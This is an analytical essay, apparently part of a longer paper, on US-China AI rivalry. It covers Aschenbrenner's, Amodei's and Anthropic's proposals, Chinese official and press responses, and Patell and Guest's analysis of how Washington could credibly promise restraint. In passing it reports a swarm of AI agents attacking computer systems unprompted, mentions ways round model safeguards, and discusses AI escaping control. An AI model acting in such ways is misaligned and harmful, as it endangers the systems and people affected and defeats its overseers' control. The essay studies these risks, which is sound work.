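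Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference was well chosen, because Chinese leaders have been asking Washington for it since the 1990s. But he would have the United States make the promise when it had least need to keep it. He also gave China reason for doubt by writing that anyone holding the power of superintelligence would find it difficult "to resist the terrible temptation" to use it. He allowed that the Chinese Communist Party might behave responsibly with that power, but thought the history of dictatorships made this too risky to rely on. A Chinese planner who had watched Kosovo and Libya could say the same about the United States. Aschenbrenner answered that the American constitution protects diversity and dissent, but this is a better reassurance for Americans than for foreigners.

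That October, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed a harder bargain in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of AI chips, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to the same resources. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which he called the stick, and offer a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same deal, which was to "give up competing with democracies" in return for all the benefits. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead.

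The phrase was unlikely to appeal to Vladimir Putin, who has called the Soviet collapse of 1991 a geopolitical catastrophe. China's leaders would have worried more about what Amodei expected to follow. He wanted democracies to offer information and AI services that autocracies could not block or monitor, and he imagined an AI version of Srdja Popovic, an activist who helped to bring down Slobodan Milosevic, "in everyone's pocket". A Chinese government that accepted the offer would get new medicines and faster growth but lose control of what its citizens read. Many of those citizens might be better off. But Jiang Zemin had warned his party about foreigners who wanted to westernise China, and Amodei was proposing to use AI to do so.

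Sympathetic Americans understood Amodei in the same way. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) endorsed his strategy and set out the order of events. China would first get AI goods and services in exchange for ending its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. Then the democracies would use AI to defeat Chinese censorship, and the Chinese people would bring about democratic reform themselves. Corr called this peaceful, and it would involve no invasion, but it also fits the "peaceful evolution" that Chinese leaders have long feared.

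The American physicist Max Tegmark opposed the entente strategy, arguing in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it was against American interests regardless of its ethics. He also reported that some people privately called it "crush China" or used the older word "hegemony". He did not name them, so his report is weak evidence of what the strategy's supporters intend.

Anthropic promised China less than its chief executive had. Its policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, urged Washington to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI capabilities, and put the existing lead at several months or more. It recommended closing the loopholes through which Chinese companies still got American chips, stopping those companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and promoting American AI abroad. According to the paper, if this succeeded, Chinese companies would not match the American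 models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and would compete for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies".

Anthropic's main offer to China was a dialogue on AI safety. It thought the talks would go best while the United States held a large advantage, which would also give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Anthropic said it respected the Chinese people and that its quarrel was with their government, a distinction Kristol and Kagan had also drawn. It had serious reasons for wanting an American lead. Chinese security agencies have used AI for mass surveillance in Xinjiang, and in a close race companies and governments on both sides would feel pressure to skip safety work. An official in Beijing could accept this reasoning and still find nothing in the paper about how the United States would limit its own use of the lead.

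The American government has promised even less. Its July 2025 AI strategy is titled *Winning the Race*. On 13 September 2026 Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, Associated Press). In the 1990s American presidents assured Moscow that their policies were not directed against Russia, whereas most talk of shared benefits from AI has come from private citizens.

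| Proposal | Lead it seeks | What rivals would get | What rivals would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | About two years, in superintelligence | Noninterference and the peaceful benefits of AI | Accept safety rules and non-proliferation, after losing the race |
| Amodei, 2024 | A clear advantage, even a temporary one, and military superiority | All the benefits of AI, and no fight with a stronger coalition | Stop competing with democracies |
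| Anthropic, May 2026 | 12 to 24 months | Talks on AI safety | Deal with the United States from a weaker position |
| Trump, September 2026 | To stay ahead and win | No offer | No terms |

### Russia, mostly left out

These proposals hardly mention Russia. Anthropic said it focused on China because only China and the United States had well-funded frontier laboratories. Russian leaders complained for decades about being excluded from important decisions, and in AI, Russia is not even the rival that Americans worry about.

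Putin's best-known remarks on AI leadership are older than any of the American proposals. In September 2017 he told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world, much as Trump said nine years later. Putin added that nobody should have a monopoly, and that if Russia came to lead, it would share its knowledge with everyone, as it did with nuclear technology. This promise of benevolent leadership seems to have reassured few people outside Russia.

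At an AI conference in Moscow in November 2023, Putin said that it would be unacceptable and dangerous for foreign AI to dominate in Russia, and complained that Western models ignored Russian culture. In December 2024 he said that Russia would develop AI with BRICS partners and other countries. In these remarks he worried more about dependence and influence than about attack. Russian companies were far behind and wanted the state's support, so he had reason to say these things whatever he thought of American intentions. His remarks are therefore poor evidence of how the Kremlin would receive an American promise of restraint.

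### The first Chinese reply

On 10 June, *Science and Technology Daily*, the official newspaper of China's science ministry, published a reply to Anthropic's May paper. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attributed the paper almost entirely to commercial motives. The reporters wrote that Anthropic charged two to three times as much as OpenAI for comparable work, and dozens of times as much as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and therefore wanted Washington to hobble its competitors and help it sell abroad. They also noted that Anthropic was advertising for geopolitical analysts at salaries of up to $295,000, and objected to a technology company telling its government how to contain China.

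They complained that Anthropic had not called for dialogue. It had, though on terms Beijing would dislike. They said they were setting aside the merits of Anthropic's proposals, and they did not answer its charges about surveillance and repression.

Anthropic has a commercial motive, since it would gain from restrictions on Chinese companies. But a company that sincerely feared Chinese AI would recommend the same restrictions, so the recommendation alone can't show whether Anthropic's fear is sincere. The difference may not matter much to a Chinese official, because China would lose access to the chips either way.

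Anthropic argued that the people in China who call the chip controls futile are mainly officials and state media, who probably hope to influence Washington, while executives at Chinese AI companies admit that the shortage of chips holds them back. One executive called the effect of getting controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic quoted the executives to support its case, but their statements also make the Chinese government's anger easier to believe, since officials would have less reason to resent controls that did not work.

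Anthropic quoted another Chinese reaction, this one to a capability rather than to the company's motives. In April, Anthropic had given selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and combine software flaws by itself. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Chinese officers had also reacted to a capability after watching the air war over Kosovo.

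The fullest criticism of the May paper came from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he listed seven unproved assumptions. He mocked the claim that world-transforming AI was two years away, saying he had heard it regularly since 2017. He also doubted that such AI would change the military balance quickly. Armies took decades to adapt to electricity, mostly through communications, transport and supply. China has been slower than the United States to put new technology to use, and its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

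Ding's first objection has held up less well than his second. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reported that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. But if Ding is right that adoption is slow, a lead of a year or two would threaten China less than either Anthropic or Beijing supposes, and China would need American promises less.

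In his footnotes, Ding addressed the claim that a large American lead would make cooperation with China easier. He was not convinced that a large lead produces safer AI. He also wrote that tighter chip controls "will undermine cooperation", especially if governments come to rely on checks built into the chips to verify an agreement. He did not say how much this would matter, and allowed that the controls might still be worthwhile. But if China learns to make all its own chips, its AI will not run on hardware that Americans designed and can inspect.

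### September 2026

Three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing Chinese AI companies of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said that everyone in the industry used distillation, including American companies, and that the accusation was further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The spokesperson added that China would take countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

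In the longer Chinese text of the statement, reported by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 in *中方：美方指控中企AI蒸餾於事無憑於法無據* (2026), the spokesperson accused Washington of wanting a world in which only the United States could win and humankind could not win together. This was the Chinese government's most direct answer to American talk of winning, and it came four days before Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins".

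Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He was worried by the speed of progress and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being told to. He proposed slowing AI development in three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Then companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

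In the same essay, he asked Washington to tighten the chip controls on China and crack down on distillation. He wrote that these measures, if done well, would slow China enough "to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. He also assured American readers that a coordinated slowdown would not have to sacrifice their country's lead.

Amodei combined a slowdown with chip controls because the Americans would lose their lead if their companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not. He told CBS News that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his plan. The controls were meant to make a slowdown safe for the United States. From China's perspective, they made it less safe, because Amodei was asking a country that was already behind to slow down while its rival tried to push it further back. This is the security dilemma again, which can arise even when neither side is lying.

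Chinese responses varied by speaker. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, was asked about the essay at a press conference on 14 September. He said all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and serve nobody. Castillo and Chan do not quote him accusing the United States of hegemony.

*China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes an editorial from the Global Times, a tabloid under the Communist Party's main newspaper. The editorial called Anthropic's essay a "Cold War playbook" intended to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" and keep China out of AI governance. The editors also argued that shutting China out would raise the risk of someone losing control of AI. The Global Times is often harsher than the foreign ministry,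 and its editorials are not statements of policy.

Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) also quotes Chinese specialists. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, said Amodei was protecting his company from cheap Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who had once worked with Amodei, said AI companies gain by making their products sound dangerous, because governments then treat the companies as strategic assets and investors value them more highly. Xiang Ligang, a veteran technology commentator, thought Amodei had contradicted himself by admitting that he needed China's cooperation while calling for restrictions on China.

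All three may believe what they said, but state journalists chose whom to quote and which words to print, so the article doesn't reliably show the range of Chinese opinion. None of the three, as quoted, said that China had to fear an American attack. The reporters took much of their other material from the West, citing the BBC and The Atlantic on sceptics who thought the essay was marketing, and an American investor who said that Amodei wanted to concentrate power in his own company. Wang Jisi had advised Party officials in 2003 to study whatever restrained American power from within, which would include the many criticisms American commentators were making.

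Xiang's objection is the best of them. Amodei could reply, without contradicting himself, that pressure often brings a rival to negotiate. But he would need to say what China could gain from negotiating. Lizzi Lee, who studies China at the Asia Society in New York, said Beijing would ask "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if the United States wants help with safety while it restricts China's access to the best chips.

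The Cold War suggests that an embargo does not rule out an agreement on safety. Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union for four decades, and during that time Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty. But the treaty set the same limits for both countries, which could already destroy each other, and Nixon had not asked Brezhnev to accept permanent second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China would refuse any agreement to slow AI that left it permanently in second place. He still wants the United States to use its leverage, by threatening trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both countries.

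Beijing also had to decide who spoke for the United States. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed Amodei's essay, while Trump dismissed the idea of slowing down and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. Chinese officials could read about both the American offer to slow down and the refusal within about two days. The limits that Amodei's programme would have placed on Americans still depended on volunteers. The US government was more likely to adopt its restrictions on China, since it already had chip controls and had just accused Chinese companies of distillation.

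### Company or country?

Some Chinese writers do not separate American companies from the American state. Xiao found in 2025 that Chinese military writers treated DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, as an arm of American power even though it was a private company with British roots.

The newspapers of 2026 took almost the opposite view, describing Anthropic as a business protecting its prices. The two views can be combined, and Liu came close to doing so when he said that talk of a Chinese threat served both American geopolitics and the valuation of AI companies. But they would lead readers to discount a promise for different reasons. Readers who see Anthropic as a business will expect it to drop its principles when they become expensive, while those who see it as an arm of the state will expect Washington to take over the technology in a crisis, whatever the company has said. Anthropic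 has made the second expectation more plausible by asking the government to act against its Chinese competitors and by describing the American lead as a deterrent.

Military writers also have professional reasons to look for threats, and their journals do not set policy. But their views matter because they write for the officers who would advise China's leaders on what an American lead in AI could do.

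### Talks in spite of the quarrel

China's government kept negotiating through all of this. In May 2026, the month Anthropic's paper came out, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open talks between their governments on AI. China's commerce ministry mentioned the agreement in its angry statement of 9 September and said it wanted "constructive and professional discussions". Reuters' sources said officials from the two countries were due in mid-September to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI.

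Xi then came to the United States for a state visit that was to include a meeting with Trump on 24 September. Afterwards, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applauded this but repeated that Washington should not loosen its chip controls.

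A hotline is a small step, since it limits neither country's AI and even a government planning to dominate the other would want one. But it gives a first, modest answer to Lee's question, and it counts against the view that distrust rules out all cooperation. It also fits China's earlier behaviour. Beijing has often denounced Washington and made worthwhile deals with it around the same time, as with the WTO agreement that followed the embassy bombing.

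Chinese officials have their own reasons to want help with AI risks. In an article published before the summit, the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, called for faster work on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks." The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the minister may have meant accidents, foreign spies or threats to the Party's rule. Anthropic acknowledged that growing numbers of Chinese researchers and policy specialists were worried about safety, but said that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety tests by 2025.

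Chinese leaders who think they might lose control of AI have a reason to want a hotline to the United States, the other country building it, even if they believe the United States is hostile. Chinese appeals for "win-win cooperation" are also weak evidence of what China wants, because officials would make them whether they wanted safety, more chips, or time to catch up.

### Six weeks in November

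On 30 November Amodei announced in the second part of his essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. He also proposed laws to limit the speed of AI development and repeated that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

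Unlike the request for chip controls, the delay would put Anthropic itself at a disadvantage. It is therefore better evidence against the charge, common in the Chinese press that autumn, that the company's warnings were a sales pitch. The disadvantage may have been small, though, since the delay was short.

Beijing could learn much less from the delay. Anthropic was slowing down voluntarily, its American competitors were free to carry on, and Amodei still wanted the United States to stay ahead. A Chinese official could conclude that Amodei was sincere about safety without learning anything about what Washington would do with the lead.

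## What could make a promise of restraint in AI believable

China's leaders would learn more from a believable promise about how the United States would use a large lead in AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how Washington could make one. They consider a lead that amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the country holding it could get its way against every rival and keep that position indefinitely. They call it "trampling" when a country uses this advantage to threaten a rival's survival, and "restraint" when it decides not to.

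Patell and Guest think AI may never confer that much power. But a government that feared such power might attack American data centres while it still could, even at the risk of nuclear war. They therefore argue that restraint is in America's own interest, because the ability to trample China or Russia is not worth such a war.

### Why today's promise may not bind tomorrow

A penalty that looks heavy now may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government that means well today may later stop doing so, because voters replace its leaders or because holding great power changes them.

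In their model, a government that wants to dominate its rival still keeps its promise if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain. To use invented numbers, such a government might gain 50 by breaking the promise today and lose 100 in trade, allies and reputation. If AI makes domination easier and more rewarding some years later, the gain might rise to 500 while the penalty stays at 100.

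| | Today | After the gain grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the promise | 50 | 500 |
| Penalty for breaking it | 100 | 100 |
| Net result of breaking it | −50 | +400 |

Only a penalty of 500 or more would then deter the government. A rival can foresee this, so the promise does not reassure the rival even today, when nobody has a reason to break it.

The rival must also guess who will be in office. Suppose a preventive war would do the rival 100 units of harm and being trampled would do it 1,000. Waiting is better for the rival if it puts the chance of being trampled below 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10 per cent. If it sees a 30 per cent chance that an aggressive president will succeed a restrained one, and the penalty for breaking the promise is too small to stop that president, it attacks.

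If the rival doubts the technology and sees only a one in five chance that the American lead will prove decisive, its estimated chance of being trampled falls to 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 per cent, and it waits. Patell and Guest think real governments are in roughly this position. They do not know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, or whether it would use it. A promise that could never convince a frightened rival who was certain the lead would be decisive might therefore be enough for one who was unsure.

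The ABM Treaty ran into both problems. Nixon signed it with the Soviet Union, which could match American missiles. By the time George W. Bush withdrew from it, Russia's economy was a small fraction of America's, and many of his officials opposed arms control on principle. Still, all five presidents between them had kept the treaty, so a change of leader alone does not have to end a promise.

### Penalties for breaking a promise

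The first mechanism that Patell and Guest consider is tying hands, in which a government arranges to be worse off later if it breaks its word. The simplest way is to promise in public, so that voters and other governments will hold a breach against it. They consider this too weak to work alone. American voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it seems to benefit the United States. Other governments punish bad faith by refusing later deals, but a country with a decisive advantage would hardly need them.

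The spoken assurances about NATO support this view, and suggest that voters can punish leaders for restraint, not just ignore it. When Yeltsin asked Clinton at Helsinki for a private promise to keep former Soviet republics out of the alliance, Clinton expected Congress to denounce it. Assurances with dates held up better, such as Gore's that nobody would join in 1995. Patell and Guest point out that a promise about AI might also need to last only until the rival catches up, and Washington has kept short, specific promises much better than long, vague ones.

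To deter a breach, they suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes and more knowledge of covert action and secret weapons programmes. The Libyan war gives reason to doubt that this would work. American law requires a president to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. In June 2011 the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, argued that the air strikes did not count as hostilities. The Obama administration thus used a narrow reading of American law to avoid the 60-day limit in the same months that it stretched the UN's limited mandate.

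Lawyers might find it even easier to argue that an attack with AI weapons falls outside legal limits on war. One bill that Patell and Guest discuss would cover only combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, and a quick strike by machines might meet neither condition. Being open about secret programmes may also alert a rival that new weapons are on the way.

### Costs that fall due whatever happens

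A sunk cost is one that a government bears immediately, whatever it does afterwards. In Kydd's account of NATO enlargement, costly steps could build trust because peaceful governments found them easier to take than aggressive ones did. Patell and Guest think a decisive advantage reverses this. An aggressive government expects to dominate everyone once it has the advantage, so it gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war and will give up at least as much to look harmless. The compensation that Washington paid after the Belgrade embassy bombing had the same defect, because an aggressive government would also have had reason to pay it.

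Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, come due later, again regardless of what the government does. Patell and Guest see the same weakness in these costs, and NATO's consultative council with Russia supports their view. The allies had to keep sending diplomats to the council, but they could do that just as easily while preparing to bomb Yugoslavia.

NATO's handling of its own troops fits their argument less well. The alliance stationed no large combat force in its new member states until after Russia seized Crimea. Giving up those forward positions would have hurt an alliance that planned to attack Russia far more than it hurt a defensive one, so NATO's restraint was evidence of its intentions. Russia did cut its forces opposite NATO in those years, although it had other reasons to. Patell and Guest miss this possibility because their model assumes that a sacrifice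 hurts restrained and aggressive governments equally. Some sacrifices hurt an aggressor more, and those are worth looking for, but they will be hard to find in AI because the computers that could design a weapon can also design a drug.

### Deposits

A reducible cost is like a deposit that a government recovers if it keeps its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over, and use them remotely. If the United States trampled a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. They consider this one of the more promising kinds of costly signal, because it would work even if nobody abroad could otherwise punish Washington and nobody at home wanted to.

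The paper acknowledges these difficulties. If a government gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to break its promise. A deposit large enough to matter may be politically unacceptable in the United States, and it will matter less as AI makes the country richer. A government able to overpower a rival might also take its chips back by force, unless the host destroyed them at once.

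No American government made such a deposit in any of the episodes since 1990. The paper's precedent for an automatic penalty is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But that penalty applied to Iran, and the United States left the agreement in 2018 without facing anything comparable.

The 2013 UN resolution on Syria's chemical weapons is a more hopeful case because it left Russia and China able to block any punishment. Keeping AI chips within a neutral host's reach would go some way towards giving them similar control over Washington's next step, which another American assurance would not do.

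### Removing the option

Patell and Guest use the term foreclosure guarantee for a step that makes trampling impossible, or nearly so. American companies might build AI that lacks the dangerous abilities, or that refuses to use them even when its operator orders it to. Developers already write documents describing how their models should behave, and could add respect for other countries' sovereignty. The limits could also be built into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes hardware that would let governments assure one another that their AI projects will not upset the balance of power, though the technology may take several years to develop.

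Other versions would restrict weapons. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. The United States could also install a switch that automatically cut power to its military data centres if the country struck first. Either device would need to be very hard to fool, because both its owner and its owner's enemies would have reasons to try.

A rival that trusted such a guarantee would have nothing to fear from American AI, but nobody yet knows how to provide one. Users still find ways to make models do what their developers forbid, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove its safety training. A rival would also have to be sure that no secret model existed anywhere in the United States. Even an AI that refused all military work might make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons, or help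 to build a successor without the limits. Patell and Guest also warn that a permanent limit would be dangerous if its designers had made a mistake.

The ABM Treaty is the nearest precedent. Either side could leave with six months' notice, but the treaty protected Russia for longer than that. It had barred a nationwide missile shield, so the United States had none ready when it withdrew, and building even a small one took years. A government might remove a limit in AI software within days. An AI treaty with the same notice period would therefore protect a rival much less, unless it limited something slow to build, such as chips or data centres.

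### Would the lead be decisive?

Washington would need to offer far less reassurance if nuclear weapons still protected its rivals. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s they might not. If an attacker's missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a missile shield is a bad investment. Pimpale thinks AI could do most of the engineering work that makes military hardware expensive. If that cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, defense would become cheaper than attack. The leading country could also afford enough satellites and underwater drones to track its rival's submarines and mobile launchers, which it could then destroy in a first strike.

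A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much depends on this. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and *I* the cost of making the attempt. A strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds:

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*

If *D* is 100 and *I* is small enough to ignore, the prize must be worth 900 when the strike has a 10 per cent chance of success, but only about 11 when the chance is 90 per cent.

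Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, whom Luisa Rodriguez interviewed about nuclear deterrence and AI on the 80,000 Hours podcast, think even a very good first strike would be a reckless gamble. According to the interview summary, a strike that was 95 per cent effective would leave the stakes unchanged. Such a strike would leave China with about 31 of its present stockpile of about 620 warheads. In the RAND volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon also expects that countermeasures could defeat an attempt to disarm a nuclear power, even if superintelligence aided the attempt.

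Countermeasures take time, however. A paper from OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. In that scenario, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went to sea, the science of detecting it would be fifty years ahead of the level expected when it retired. Even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025).

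Other American analysts doubt that supremacy will arrive in a single moment. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay of February 2026, expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with years between a discovery and a usable product. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argues that a country with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, would still need to turn it into wealth and military power at a bearable cost, and might sometimes fail.

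AI progress has sped up in 2026, so Mazarr's gradual path looks less certain than it did in February. But his point about production still holds, even for Pimpale's scenario. Tens of thousands of interceptors and a ring of radar satellites would take years to launch, in full view of Moscow and Beijing, so a sudden decisive lead by this route is unlikely. Rivals would have time to respond, and Pimpale expects them to do so before the shield is finished, with larger arsenals and faster launch procedures.

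In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give reasons to doubt that this fear would lead to preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and few would attack a nuclear power to stop research that looks harmless. Rendall et al. add that leaders might take the risk if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

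### Is seeking the lead the real provocation?

In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing for superintelligence provokes a rival whatever the winner promises to do with it. They call this the Manhattan Trap. If superintelligence would bring military dominance, as supporters of a race believe, China has good reason to treat an American project as a threat to its existence. China would have to choose between accepting permanent subordination and attacking.

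Katzke and Futerman say the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather that neither built superintelligence and will race only if it thinks the other is racing. They believe imperfect monitoring would be enough, because such a project needs enormous data centres that spies can find. Finding these is much easier than proving that no dangerous model exists, which is the check Patell and Guest need. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which may make projects harder to find.

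Max Tegmark, who called the plan for a democratic lead a delusion, thinks the race would have no winner to make promises. He calls it a suicide race because both countries lose if either builds an AI that nobody can control.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that each great power threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for an AI monopoly, by hacking its training runs or, in the extreme, bombing its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". Hendrycks later wrote with Adam Khoja that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never considered whether a state could earn that trust.

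The earlier record partly supports Hendrycks. Jiang Zemin credited China's nuclear weapons with keeping it from attack. But those weapons protected China through the threat of retaliation. Mazarr argues that Hendrycks and his co-authors reverse this logic, because their scheme depends on a standing threat to strike first. Neither country could destroy hundreds of the other's AI sites without nuclear weapons. Neither would know when the critical moment had come, and each would watch the other with growing paranoia.

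Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, though he does not expect them to believe the promise fully. He also proposes that the United States disperse and protect its data centres, improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and avoid falling decisively behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise prefer a resilient AI industry to an all-out race. Resilience seems the most practical of the proposals, because a country needs less proof before accepting a promise if it can survive the other side breaking it. But Mazarr applies the idea mostly to American defences, and it would have to work for China's as well.

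CNAS wants talks with China too, but some of its other advice would undermine them. It recommends an exercise to test when the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first. Governments plan for many things they never do, but a Chinese official who read these recommendations would find a promise not to interfere much harder to believe.

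### The danger of promising too much

Advocates of a democratic lead object that restraint might let a worse power dominate. Leopold Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence in the wrong hands could make totalitarian rule permanent, and Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable because such AI could aid coercion and manipulation. A US promise to weaken its own AI would not constrain China. Patell and Guest focus on what Washington could do alone and leave mutual commitments to later research. That is a serious gap, because few American politicians would accept a one-sided limit.

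Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled an American AI stronger than every foreign army would also be stronger than Congress and the courts. A limit that reassured Beijing might therefore protect Americans too.

A harder problem is what the promise should cover. Patell and Guest limit theirs to a rival's survival as a country, which would leave Washington free to compete, impose sanctions and argue for human rights. But Chinese leaders have worried for decades about the survival of Communist Party rule. They would want the promise to rule out AI-written propaganda and help for dissidents, while Dario Amodei's plan for spreading democracy depended on giving people in autocracies AI that their governments could not block. A promise broad enough to satisfy the Party would abandon its opponents, and Clinton faced the same kind of choice between Russia and Poland.

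### Where the comparison with the 1990s fails

None of the earlier episodes tested a promise made by a country with a decisive advantage. Russia and China could have retaliated with nuclear weapons throughout these episodes, and the countries that American aircraft bombed were much weaker. The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 comes closer to such a test. The United States did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union, but it had few bombs for most of that time, and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe.

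The earlier promises also came from governments, which controlled their armies, whereas private companies now build the most capable AI. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, another Washington think-tank paper, puts Amazon's 2025 investment in AI infrastructure at $100 billion and Google's at $85 billion, more than most countries spend on national security. A company cannot promise how the American military will behave, and a president needs new laws to bind the companies. Patell and Guest reply that the government can buy what it needs from the companies, and that rivals will assume close ties even where none exist. Both points are fair, but they mean Beijing would want commitments from the White House and the companies together.

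An AI lead may also be much shorter than the one Wohlforth described in 1999. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the writer Dan Wang, who says China is behind the United States "but not by years" and doubts that Americans could monopolise superintelligence any more than they could the bomb. American AI models are also easier to copy than American aircraft carriers, because Chinese companies can train their own models on the answers American ones give. A short lead makes restraint easier to promise, since the promise need not last long. But a short lead is not reassuring if Aschenbrenner is right that "mere months could be decisive", a line quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

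An AI might escape its makers' control and threaten everyone, a danger that NATO's expansion did not pose. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that such shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to give away its methods for keeping AI under control, much as it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think this would also signal that Washington does not want a race. The signal would be weak, because even a government bent on domination would want Chinese AI to stay under control. But the methods would be useful to China whatever Washington's motives were.

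China has changed most since 1999, when it was buying Russian weapons and asking for American help to join the WTO. According to CSIS, it now controls 98 per cent of the world's supply of gallium, a metal used in electronics, and processes 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes how China is also enlarging its nuclear arsenal while the United States and Russia upgrade theirs. China's strength makes Americans more reluctant to give up an advantage, but it also gives China more to offer in return. Yeltsin had little to trade at Helsinki for the promise he wanted, whereas Xi Jinping could offer minerals, or limits on China's own AI, in exchange for limits on America's.
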